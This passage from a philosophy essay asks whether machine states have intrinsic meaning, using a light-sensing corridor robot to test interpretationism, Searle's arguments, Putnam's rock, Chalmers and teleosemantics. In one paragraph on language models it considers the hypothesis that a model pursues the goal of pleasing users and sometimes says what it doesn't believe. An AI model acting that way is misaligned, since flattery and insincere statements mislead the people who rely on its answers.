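An interpretation in their sense has two parts. A map assigns to each machine state a probability distribution over hidden conditions in the world, which serves as the machine's beliefs. A model specifies how likely each hidden condition and sensor reading is to come next. The interpretation is consistent if the machine's changes follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose that the machine is in state y, receives the reading s and can then move to state y′. For every hidden condition h, we need

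P(h and s, given y) = P(s, given y) × B(h, given y′),

where the model and the old beliefs determine the two Ps, and B is the belief that the map assigns to the new state.

For the robot, take a model from the log of 100 visits. The door is open half the time, regardless of the previous visit. Open doors go with light 90% of the time and closed doors 10% of the time. Then the chance of light is 0.5, and we can test three readings of R = 1:

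| Reading of R = 1 | Chance of the condition together with light | Chance of light × belief | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90% likely that the door is open" | 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Yes |
| "Certainly light" | 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | Yes |
| "60% likely that the door is open" | 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | No |

Similarly, the calculation for R = 0 gives two consistent readings, "10% likely that the door is open" and "certainly dark". So the test rules out one way of reading the register but doesn't distinguish between two others.

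The assumption that doors vary independently matters. If the door stays as it was between visits 80% of the time, a reasoner who sees light now should be about 96% sure the door is open if they were 90% sure it was open last time, but only about 76% sure if they were 90% sure it was closed. R is 1 in both cases, so no single probability about the door fits the register under this model, while "certainly light" still does.

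We could still keep the 90% reading by saying that the robot wrongly treats each visit as independent. Virgo and colleagues permit this, because the model is part of the interpretation and need not match the world. A machine can then have consistent but false beliefs, which the strict definition of knowledge in the previous section ruled out. But this also allows the reading "90% likely that the door is closed", if we pair it with a model in which closed doors usually let in light and open ones don't. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a machine's internal dynamics can't determine which interpretation is correct, and leave open whether a designer's intention or a history of selection might.

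The definition is also sensitive to small errors. If R had a one-in-a-million chance of taking the wrong value, regardless of the light and its previous value, every change of state would be possible under every reading. Virgo and colleagues prove that such a machine allows only trivial interpretations, in which every state has the same beliefs. They expect similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning, which a slightly faulty robot would need.

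*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't directly see the state of the world. The machine must now act optimally given the beliefs and goal ascribed to it, as well as update correctly. Suppose getting through an open door is worth 1 to the robot and hitting a closed one is worth −c. If R = 1 means "90% likely that the door is open", driving has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1c, and staying put is worth 0. The robot drives, so we can't ascribe a goal in which c is more than 9. But we could also interpret R = 1 as "certainly light" and ascribe the goal of moving whenever it is light, and that interpretation would pass too.

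The work has continued with *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), on attributing goals and beliefs to random processes, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects interpretation maps with the kind of internal model that Weinstein and colleagues looked for in robots.

### Egan's explanatory gloss

Frances Egan accepts that explanatory purposes decide content, but she gives content a smaller role than Dennett does. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she separates a scientific theory of a cognitive ability from the gloss scientists put on it. The theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, one early mechanism smooths the image and computes where brightness changes sharply. Scientists say it represents edges because,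 in our surroundings, those changes usually occur at the edges of objects. In a world where they didn't, the mechanism would compute the same function, but "edge" would no longer be the right word.

On this view, the internal states and the computation are real, but what the states are about in everyday terms belongs to the gloss. The robot's circuit computes whether the light is above a threshold. Someone explaining how the robot gets out of the building may say that R represents an open door, while someone repairing the sensor may say that it represents light, and neither would be wrong. If Egan is right, scientists can talk about content without deciding whether the register has a meaning of its own, but then the success of their explanations is no evidence that it does.

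### Language models

Interpretationism has become a practical matter because many people already talk to language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, as if they had beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether the theory supports treating the models this way. One worry is that such models only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only by writing might still have beliefs and desires, and that engineers have also connected language models to robot arms.

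Goldstein and Levinstein take instability more seriously. A slight change in the wording of a question could make the models of that time behave very differently, and a system whose behavior keeps changing is hard to describe as pursuing a goal. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a new agent, so the one playing chess today is not the one that wrote poetry yesterday. Another is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The two replies differ on how many agents there are and what they want, and Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence, mostly from GPT-3 and GPT-4, doesn't settle whether the models have beliefs and desires.

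Others distrust the method. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that people instinctively see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation, and that this instinct misleads them about language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that the models really have the intentionality that people attribute to them. An interpretationist can agree that first impressions are unreliable, since the theory requires ascriptions that keep predicting behavior over time. But anyone who thinks real intentionality requires more than this has rejected the theory.

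Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, follows Dennett's tradition and rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for both silicon and brains. He defines intentionality as the existence of a finite mechanism that generates correct and independent outputs over a domain. A human questioner detects this mechanism but doesn't create it. A system "knows" a domain if it can produce ever more independent outputs as the domain grows without its description getting longer, as a multiplication procedure can but a multiplication table can't. By this standard the corridor robot presumably has no intentionality, because it has only two outputs and nothing in it generalises. McCarthy, by contrast, was willing to ascribe three beliefs to a thermostat.

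The measure helps answer an old objection to theories based on behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up stored replies. Choi calculates that covering every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary would take 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Such a machine would pass a test of conversation, but its description would be enormous relative to what it could do, so it would count as memorising.

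Choi calls his account a competing frame and doesn't claim to refute Searle. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), also about language models, keeps the distinction that Choi rejects. Choi's account relies on a domain in which someone has already specified what counts as correct. He argues that fixing the domain removes ambiguities about meaning. It does, but the question about the corridor robot was whether its domain is doors or light.

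### When several ascriptions fit

McCarthy proposed that, when ascriptions tie, a machine believes only what all the reasonably good ones agree on. Suppose one reading of R = 1 gives the robot the belief that there is light, and another gives it the belief that the door is open. If beliefs include their obvious consequences, the two readings share little besides "there is light or the door is open", a belief nobody would have thought to ascribe to the robot.

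His other answer was that ties disappear in larger systems. Dennett argues similarly in *True Believers*. A simple thermostat could control almost anything if someone connected it differently, but the more ways a system has of sensing and acting on its surroundings, the harder it is to swap one subject matter for another without rebuilding it. This is plausible, though the formal work shows that internal complexity isn't enough. For a machine of any size, we can exchange "open" and "closed" throughout the map and the model, and a consistent interpretation will stay consistent. To exclude the swapped version, we have to require that the beliefs suit the machine's actual surroundings, as Dennett's second step does. That requirement excludes the absurd readings of R, but it doesn't decide between light and doors, because both suit the corridor.

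The bolder reply is that the remaining ties between interpretations are harmless. Donald Davidson compared them to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers to describe the same temperatures. The comparison works fairly well for two of the interpretations of the robot's state, "certainly light" and "90% likely that the door is open". Given the statistics of the corridor, each can be converted into the other. Neither makes the robot wrong about the five visits with a lamp behind a closed door, since a 90% probability allows for some closed doors.

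But the conversion depends on the building. If the robot is moved to a building where half the closed doors have a lamp on, the door will be open on only about 64% of lit visits. "Certainly light" is still right, but "90% likely that the door is open" is badly overconfident. The plain reading "the door is open" differs from "light" even in the original corridor, because the register is sometimes wrong on the first reading and never wrong on the second. Switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius, by contrast, never changes whether a thermometer counts as broken.

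This hardly matters to someone who wants to predict or repair the robot, because they can choose whichever reading suits the job. But it matters a good deal to whether the robot's state is about something by itself. If an interpreter's purpose determines the reading because the facts about the robot and its surroundings don't, then that part of the content is derived.

Dennett accepts this and applies it to people. In *Real Patterns*, he allows that two interpreters could ascribe different beliefs to the same person, and even make somewhat different predictions, with no deeper fact about which of them was right. Searle replied to the general idea in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987). He argued that he knows whether he himself means a rabbit or a part of a rabbit, even if no observer of his behaviour could tell, so a theory that leaves this open omits meaning. Dennett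 would treat Searle's confidence as something else for an interpreter to explain.

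## The objection that meaning needs a conscious interpreter

Searle is sure that he means a rabbit because he thinks a conscious person's thoughts are about things without anyone's help. A state of a computer, in his view, is about something only if conscious people use it that way. His best-known argument for this dates from 1980, and Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, added another. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

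1. Neither a symbol's physical properties nor the rules for handling it give it a meaning.
2. Physical properties don't even make something a symbol. A voltage is a 1 only because somebody uses it as a 1.
3. Conscious beings have thoughts that are about things without anyone having assigned them a meaning, and nothing else has such states.
4. Therefore, a machine's state is about something only if conscious beings have assigned it a meaning.

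Even if the claims about symbols are correct, they show only that a program doesn't supply meaning. Meaning could still come from some other unconscious source, such as a history of natural selection. Only the claim that "nothing else has such states" rules this out, so the conclusion depends on that claim more than on anything about computers.

### From the Chinese room to the wall

The claim that rules don't give symbols meaning comes from John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment of 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the ones passed in. The rules identify the characters only by shape. With a good enough rulebook, his answers could convince Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language, but he would still understand no Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does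 when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

Some critics proposed putting the room inside a robot with a camera and motors. Searle answered that the camera would only give the person more symbols. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that the room contains two systems, the person's brain and the marks on paper that he moves, and that we should expect each to have its own mind. If so, the person's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether anything in the room understands it.

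In 1980, Searle assumed that computers really handle symbols, but by 1990 he thought this was a mistake. Engineers define a carburettor by its physical effect, which limits what it can be made from, but they define a computer by its 0s and 1s. Almost anything can serve as a 0 or a 1, including voltages, water in pipes or, in one writer's example, pigeons trained to peck.

If a system runs a program whenever some pattern in it has the same form as the program, then the wall behind Searle is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of its moving molecules has that form. Searle allows that a stricter definition of computing could probably exclude the wall, but he argues that no definition would remove the need for a user. A rock may be shaped like a chair, but it doesn't function as a chair until somebody sits on it or regards it as one. Similarly, a pattern in someone's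 brain may have the same form as a text editor, but that wouldn't mean the brain was editing text. As *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) explains, this claim differs from the Chinese room argument because Searle is questioning whether a machine has any symbols that could have a meaning.

Dennett had suggested doing without the user by breaking a computation into steps so simple that they need no intelligence. A machine multiplies six by eight by adding, and it adds by switching 0s and 1s. Searle replies that somebody still has to interpret the states as 0s and 1s. Nobody thinks we explain hammering by saying that a nail computes from the force of the hammer how far to go into a board. Searle argues that a pocket calculator only behaves as if it followed rules, whereas a person doing long division consciously follows them, and her doing so explains what she writes down.

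### Putnam's rock

Searle gave no method for finding WordStar in a wall. Hilary Putnam had published one in 1988 for simpler machines called finite automata, which have a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows each one. Chalmers sets out Putnam's construction in detail.

Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s1 be the set of all the exact states that it passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Now define two new states:

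A = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

B = s2 or s4 or s6

The rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as an automaton that alternates between A and B would. If we want it to run a cycle of three states instead, we define A as s1, s4 or s7, B as s2 or s5, and C as s3 or s6:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
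| Three-state automaton | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical object runs every automaton of this kind. If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds.

Chalmers objects that the rock merely happened to go through this sequence, not that the definitions of A and B are strange. To run the automaton, the rock would have to reliably go into a B state whenever it was in an A state. If somebody had kicked the rock halfway through the fourth minute, its state a minute later would probably not have been in s5, and might have had no label at all. An automaton may also have rules for states that it doesn't enter on a given run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those.

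The difference matters most for machines with inputs. Suppose that on seven visits to the corridor the light is on, off, on, off, on, off and on, so the robot's register R goes through 1010101. If we relabel the rock's A as 1 and its B as 0, the rock's sequence matches R's. But seven visits allow 2⁷ = 128 patterns of light. R would have followed any of them, whereas the rock's sequence matches only the one that occurred.

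Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument to see how much it can prove. Suppose an object contains a clock, which runs through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can label the clock's states to match any run of an automaton and use other dial settings for runs that start from other states. All the required transitions are now reliable, so the object implements every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers takes this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

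Adding inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. If an object keeps a complete record of its inputs, each possible history leaves it in a different state, and we can again label the states however we like, as long as the outputs are right. For example, a device that records every number entered on a dial and always prints 0 would count as running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 whatever the answer.

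Chalmers therefore requires a machine's state to have separate parts, located in different places, each of which affects the others as the program specifies. An object could still meet this requirement trivially if every part recorded the previous state of all the parts. But with three parts, it would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers admits that his definition ought to exclude even this imaginary object, though no real object could meet the requirement this way.

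Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion, that over a limited time any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton does on one particular run. This challenges anyone who thinks that computation produces consciousness, because it is odd that what a system experiences now should depend on transitions that never happen. It is less of a problem for accounts of aboutness, because what a state indicates can depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. A fuel needle stuck at "full" matches a full tank, but it doesn't indicate that the tank is full, because it would point there even if the tank were empty.

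### One gate, two computations

Chalmers's conditions stop us from finding any program we like in a rock, but they don't give each machine just one program. Take an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
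| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high voltage counts as 1, the gate computes AND, since it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage counts as 0, it computes OR, since it gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings are correct for all four combinations of inputs, including any that never occur, so Chalmers's requirement doesn't rule out either one. The circuit doesn't make high voltage a 1 either, and some early electronic computers used the opposite convention, as Curtis-Trudel notes in *Computation in Context*.

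Chalmers accepts that an observer can choose which of several automata to talk about, and even that one object might have two minds if it ran two suitable programs. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, thinks such cases undermine the view that the right computation is enough for a mind.

We could reply that AND and OR are just two names for one structure here. On either reading, the output has a certain value only when both inputs have it, and this holds whether or not anyone interprets the gate. But sometimes the two computations differ by more than a swap of labels. Suppose a device has three voltage levels, and its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If high counts as 1 and low as 0, the device computes AND when medium counts as 0 and OR when medium counts as 1.

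The rest of the machine may settle which voltages count as the same state. If the output goes to a motor that starts only at high voltage, low and medium voltages have the same effect, which is a good reason to count them as one state. That reason comes from the motor, not from an observer, but it doesn't determine what the state is about.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026) argues on similar grounds that no program could make a machine conscious. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but says the paper doesn't express his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). If his argument works, it also shows that a computer's states have no meaning of their own.

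He starts from the usual definition of what it is for a machine to carry out a computation, which he presents as a diagram. The corridor robot can fill it in:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | A: "the door is open" | A′: "go through" |
| Machine | p: raised voltage in R | p′: motor running |

A mapping f takes the bottom row to the top, so that f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. The machine carries out the computation if going along the bottom and then up always gives the same result as going up and then along the top.

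The voltages in this diagram are in the machine, but Lerchner takes A and A′ to be concepts, which exist only in somebody's mind. He takes f to be an association in that person's mind between voltages and concepts. He calls the person a "mapmaker" because "observer" suggests someone who merely looks on. Without a mapmaker, he argues, only the bottom row of the diagram is left.

The natural reply is that circuits settle into separate states by themselves. Lerchner agrees that a transistor can settle at 5 volts, which he calls discretisation, but he distinguishes this from "alphabetization", the assignment of stable states to a fixed set of symbols such as 0 and 1. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation because, he says, the mapmaker has decided to count both voltages as the same symbol.

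This overstates the mapmaker's role. If the robot's motor runs the same way at 2.0 and 2.1 volts, the two voltages are equivalent in their effect on the motor, whatever the engineer calls them. Engineers choose the motor and its threshold, but once they have built the robot, the equivalence no longer depends on them. The mapmaker is still responsible for calling the state "1", and perhaps for saying what it is about.

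Lerchner also imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key used to decode them, the voltages can be read as a melody, the same melody backwards, or stock prices. The example works because nothing connects the device to music or the stock market. R, by contrast, depends on the light in the corridor.

Lerchner accepts that sensors and motors can connect a robot's internal symbols to things outside it, and that this solves the part of the problem that concerns reference. But he denies that the robot thereby makes sense of anything. In his view, a program does not become an experiencing subject when somebody gives it a camera, just as a weather model does not become the weather when somebody connects it to live instruments. He adds that an outside mapmaker calibrated the converter that turns the sensor's voltage into numbers. But the original question was whether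 R could be about light, not whether the robot experiences anything. If R can refer to light without experience, it already has part of what aboutness requires.

Lerchner thinks an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution, whatever program it ran. Like Searle, he does not claim that only living things can be conscious.

### Are concepts made of experience?

Lerchner's argument depends on the premise that concepts are constituted by experience. If they are, and if the top row of the diagram consists of concepts, then computation requires someone with experiences, and people who hope to produce consciousness through computation have the dependence backwards.

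In Chalmers's version of the diagram, however, the top row contains the states of an automaton rather than concepts, and the automaton's rules define those states completely. The mapping is a mathematical function, which, like the ratio of two planets' masses, need not be in anyone's mind. Lerchner needs a reason to replace these states with concepts such as "red" or "pain".

Lerchner argues that human concepts originate in experience. On his account, someone who has the concept of red has seen many red things, ignored their differences and kept what the experiences had in common. He considers the objection that a clustering program, which sorts data into groups of similar items, can find what red things have in common without any experience. He replies that the program has only found a dense region in a mathematical space, and that this isn't a subject's concept unless an experience of red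 anchors it. But the objector denies that a concept needs this anchor, and Lerchner assumes that it does without arguing for it.

It is also doubtful that concepts are constituted by experience just because they originate in it. A child might learn what a triangle is by drawing in sand, but sand is not part of the concept of a triangle. The account is most persuasive for colours and pains, and much less so for prime numbers. Even with colours, a person blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red and can be wrong about which other fruits are red.

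Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and would switch in the same way if the voltage referred to nothing. This is true, but a neuron fires because of its voltage and chemistry too. Lerchner can reply that experience is itself a physical process in the organism and so has physical effects. But then someone who thinks R's content consists in a physical relation to light, or in R's history, can say that this content is physical too. So the argument doesn't show that experience is the only physical thing that could give a state its content.

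### Mechanisms, playing cards and types

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, agree with Lerchner and show that many people had made similar points before him. Alfred Korzybski warned in 1933 that a map is not the territory. Besides Searle, Bishop and Nasuto cite Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who argued in 1986 that what a computer is doing depends on the human practices in which it is used. In Bishop's example, a program that plays chess could also control a strip of coloured lamps in an art installation, with each square of the board corresponding to a lamp and each piece to a colour. Whether the program's states are about chess pieces or lamps then seems to depend on what someone connects it to, much as the meaning of the drinks machine's state changed in Panama.

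Bishop and Nasuto also challenge what they consider the best modern defence of computation, the mechanistic view developed by Gualtiero Piccinini, Marcin Miłkowski and others. On this view, certain physical mechanisms compute, and they need no interpreter to do so. Two voltages count as different digits if the difference affects how the mechanism works. Miłkowski adds that natural selection can give a mechanism a function without a designer. Ryota Kanai, who defends a related view of consciousness, objects to Lerchner that a mechanism, unlike a map, needs no mapmaker.

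Bishop and Nasuto have two main replies to this. One is that if two different machines can perform the same computation, the computation must be a type to which both belong, and because types are abstract, somebody has to decide what belongs to them. But every general term in science refers to a type, so this argument would apply to all of them. Bishop and Nasuto themselves hold that consciousness requires metabolism, and yeast cells and whales both metabolise. If belonging to a type required a mapmaker, metabolising would require one too. Presumably they would say that organisms metabolise whether or not anyone has a word for it, but Kanai can say the same about causal organisation.

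Their other reply is stronger. Selection might favour an animal with a gate like the one in the table because the gate helps the animal survive. But the animal benefits equally whether we call what the gate does AND or OR, so selection can't have favoured one over the other. The mechanistic view can treat both as descriptions of one mechanism, which seems good enough for most scientific purposes. But if an account of content needed the state to mean "both" as opposed to "either", the mechanism alone would not give it that meaning.

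Bishop and Nasuto also don't think that living tissue is enough. Nasuto and others built a robot controlled by rat neurons growing on a grid of electrodes, and they saw no sign of understanding or independent agency. This is weak evidence, since few theories would predict much understanding in a dish of cells, but it shows that Bishop and Nasuto don't simply prefer neurons to silicon. They think such a robot lacks a stake in its own survival.

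Curtis-Trudel instead accepts that a rock might run every automaton. He compares this to counting. Gottlob Frege observed that if you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask for "the number", they can't answer until they know whether you want cards or packs. The pile is 52 cards and also one pack, but we don't conclude that counting is trivial. On this account, computation is likewise relative to a labelling scheme, which groups a system's physical states and assigns a value to each group. Once we choose a scheme, we can test whether a circuit computes AND, and it may fail the test.

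On Preston's reconstruction, Searle argues that computation is relative to observers but a state's having a certain content is not, so computation can never be enough for content. Dennett would reject the claim about content. But even if that claim is true, the conclusion doesn't follow as easily as it seems to. In the playing-card example, I can choose whether to count cards or packs, but not how many cards there are. Similarly, somebody has to decide to describe a machine as an automaton, but the causal structure that makes the description true would be there anyway. Observer-independent content could depend on that structure.

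Searle might not find this very troubling. He never denied that the patterns are there, only that having them amounts to computing. Chalmers's conditions describe in detail what causes what in a machine. This supports the claim that the machine computes, but it doesn't show that the machine's states are about anything.

### The register without its readers

For Searle, the corridor robot contains only a sensor, some voltages and a motor. We call one voltage "1" and say that it stands for light or for an open door. On the ten visits when the light and the door didn't match, the robot made no mistake unless somebody was using R to keep track of the door. R's content is therefore derived or absent, and a more complicated program wouldn't change that.

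The case against R being *intrinsically* a symbol is fairly good. The gate shows that a machine's physical behaviour can leave open which function it computes, and researchers who decode neural networks face a related problem of arbitrary mappings. But R might represent something without being a symbol in Searle's sense. R depends on light because of how the sensor works, and would still depend on it in an abandoned building. An argument that programs have no meaning doesn't settle whether that dependence, with or without a suitable history, could amount to content, because that question is about R as a physical device.

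It's also unclear how consciousness would help. Suppose the robot had a faint experience of brightness whenever R was 1. The experience would be the same on the 45 visits when the light came through the door and on the 5 when it came from a lamp. Would it be an experience of light, or of an open door? Two people looking down the corridor could have the same visual experience, and one could take it as an experience of light and the other as an experience of an open door. Searle holds that a visual experience of a car coming toward him is already about the car, and that specific processes in his brain cause it. Even if he's right, an account of content still has to explain why those processes cause an experience of a car, and not just of a growing patch of colour.

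Mental states can also have content without being experienced. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Searle argued elsewhere that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could become conscious. That helps to decide which states have content, but not what their content is. Mark Bickhard's regress argument raises the problem of the interpreter without relying on consciousness, so someone could reject everything Searle says about experience and still doubt that R means anything to the robot.

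## Meaning as a function acquired by selection or training

A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. It keeps this function even after it stops beating, and would have it even if no biologist had studied it. Teleosemantics is the view that a state's content depends in a similar way on what natural selection, learning or training shaped the state to do.

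If a state's meaning depends on its function, the state can misrepresent. A state whose function is to indicate an open door can occur when the door is closed, just as a heart can fail to pump. No one has to choose which of the state's many correlations matter for its meaning, because only some of them explain why the system has the state or uses it as it does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that functions can explain original intentionality only if they don't depend on anyone's intentions. A trackpad is for moving a cursor because its designer meant it to be, and a theory that relied on functions of that kind would be circular. The functions can come from sources other than evolution. David Papineau, one of the first to develop the theory, included learning, and Dretske included conditioning. Without these other sources,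 the theory would explain little about machines or most human concepts.

### Dretske's three types

In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske asks what makes a state depend on the thing it represents, and what gives it the job of indicating that thing. His answers divide representational systems into three types:

| Type | What makes the state depend on its object | What gives it the function of indicating | Example |
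|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional symbols | People | People | Coins and popcorn that stand for basketball players |
| Natural signs that people put to use | Physical causes | People | A fuel gauge |
| Systems whose indicating function is their own | Physical causes | Natural selection or learning | An animal that has learned to respond to a tone |

A coin used to represent a player on a table follows the player's movements only if someone keeps moving it. A fuel gauge tracks the fuel level without such help, but people still give it the function of indicating that level.

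Suppose a rat has a brain state, N, that occurs when a tone sounds. At first N has no effect on the rat's paws. But pressing a bar brings food only during the tone, so N gradually comes to cause pressing, which it would not have done if it had occurred at random. On Dretske's account, N now has the function of indicating the tone, and if a passing truck sets it off, N misrepresents. The account also gives content a role in explaining behavior. N's chemistry explains how it moves the paw, but the rat's brain came to connect N to the paw because of what N indicated.

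### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan starts from how a state is used. On her account, a representation is a message between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has shaped to work together. When a beaver sees danger, it slaps the water with its tail and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means that there is danger there and then. It could mean this even if most splashes were false alarms. Dretske's strict notion of indication requires that a signal guarantee what it indicates, at least under suitable background conditions, whereas Millikan requires only that splashes coincided with danger often enough to explain why beavers still respond to them. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) similarly holds that the behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines the call's content.

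The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the mechanism that consumes the signal shoots out the tongue. That mechanism helped earlier frogs when it fed them, so Millikan takes the signal to mean "frog food here, now". A honeybee's dance varies more systematically. Its length and direction correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, so a dance can have a definite content even if no bee has performed exactly that dance before.

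Dretske and Millikan disagree about certain ocean bacteria that thrive only where there is little oxygen. The bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down into the sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. Dretske thought we could describe this apparent mistake in two ways. The magnetosome misrepresents if its function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, it is correct and the bacterium is just unlucky.

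Millikan answers that the magnetic field does the bacterium no good by itself. The magnet's pull benefits the parts that move the bacterium only when it is toward water with little oxygen, so that is what the pull represents, and the bar magnet makes it misrepresent. Dretske instead concluded in 1986 that a state has a definite content only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If a creature has only one sense, or even several, we can always say that the state represents a list of nearer causes, such as "magnetic north or dim light". But if the creature can keep adding to the list, no fixed list can be the state's content. This requirement seems to deny definite content to perceptions that an animal doesn't have to learn, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

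### Training the corridor robot

Suppose the robot starts with no connection between R and its motor, and drives forward on every visit during training. When R = 1, the connection from that state to driving gains a point if the robot gets through the doorway and loses a point if it hits the door. Over the 100 visits in the log, the connection gains 45 points and loses 5, for a total of 40. A similar connection from R = 0 totals 5 − 45 = −40. If a positive total makes the robot drive and a negative one makes it stay put, the trained robot behaves exactly like the original.

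The link from R = 1 to driving exists because the door was usually open when R was 1. So R = 1 means "door open", and it is wrong on the five visits with a lamp on behind a closed door. By the same reasoning, R = 0 means "door closed" and is wrong on the five dark visits when the door was open. The account also offers an answer to the disjunction problem, since R = 1 can't mean "open door or lamp on" if the visits with the lamp lost points and so can't be part of the reason the link exists.

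An engineer who knows that light usually means an open door could solder the same link. The two circuits might be identical, but in the soldered robot, R's function would depend on how people use the robot, as a fuel gauge's function does. If a new owner used it as a cart that moves around a greenhouse during the day, R's function would change. In the trained robot, the link depends on what happened at the door, and the trainer need not have known that R existed.

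The function doesn't belong to the trainer merely because someone decided that getting through the doorway should earn points. An experimenter also decided that the bar should deliver food to the rat. A better objection to treating the function as the robot's own is that the rat needed the food, whereas the robot didn't need to leave the corridor. Whether this difference matters depends on whether a function must benefit the system that has it, and Dretske and Millikan disagree with theorists of autopoiesis about what would count as such a benefit.

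In his 2018 theory, Nicholas Shea allows design to supply the relevant functions, along with natural selection, learning and contributions to a system's own survival. But he also requires the system to produce its result in response to a range of inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, and a robot that responds only to light presumably doesn't either, however it got its wiring. The robot might meet it if it could also detect a draught from the doorway.

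### Light, an open door or a way through

Even for the trained robot, the training could have selected more than one thing. On the successful visits, light set R to 1, the light came from an open door, and the open door gave the robot a safe way through. Karen Neander describes a similar case in biology. A change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes lets them take up more oxygen, so they can graze on higher ground, where the pasture is richer, and they have more offspring. Natural selection favoured the change because of all these effects, so it isn't obvious which one is its function.

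The candidates for R disagree about when the robot is wrong:

| Situation when R = 1 | "Light" | "Door open" | "Safe way through" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, door closed | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Daylight, door open, crate in the doorway | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Sensor fault in the dark, door closed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Millikan's account favours "safe way through", because that is what made driving successful. Neander's theory of perception probably favours "door open". She holds that a perceptual state represents what the system was selected to respond to, and a system can only respond to what affects it. Open doors affect R by letting in light, but a crate just beyond the doorway might not affect R. The theory would probably favour "door open" over "light" because responding to light was a means of responding to open doors, and not the other way round. This assumes that the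 same process shaped both the sensor and the link to the motor. Similarly, Neander thinks that the frog represents something small, dark and moving, because its eyes can't detect nutritional value.

Paul Pietroski uses an imaginary species, the kimu, to argue against Millikan. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs when they see red and makes them enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's account, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts the result, but replies that what causes a state can differ from what it represents. Otherwise, she says, no animal could perceive something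 as food, since nutritional value is invisible.

Neander's account also has a drawback. On her view, a frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet makes no perceptual mistake, although it gets no food. It misrepresents only in cases like brain damage, when it may snap at an experimenter's hand. Others, including Dennett, accept that a simple creature's states have no single exact content, which is a reasonable view of the robot's states too. On both Millikan's and Neander's accounts, R is wrong when a lamp is on behind a closed door, so history can rule out some readings even if it doesn't pick out one. But if we choose between "door open" and "safe way through" according to what we want to explain, that part of the content is still observer-relative.

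### Swampman

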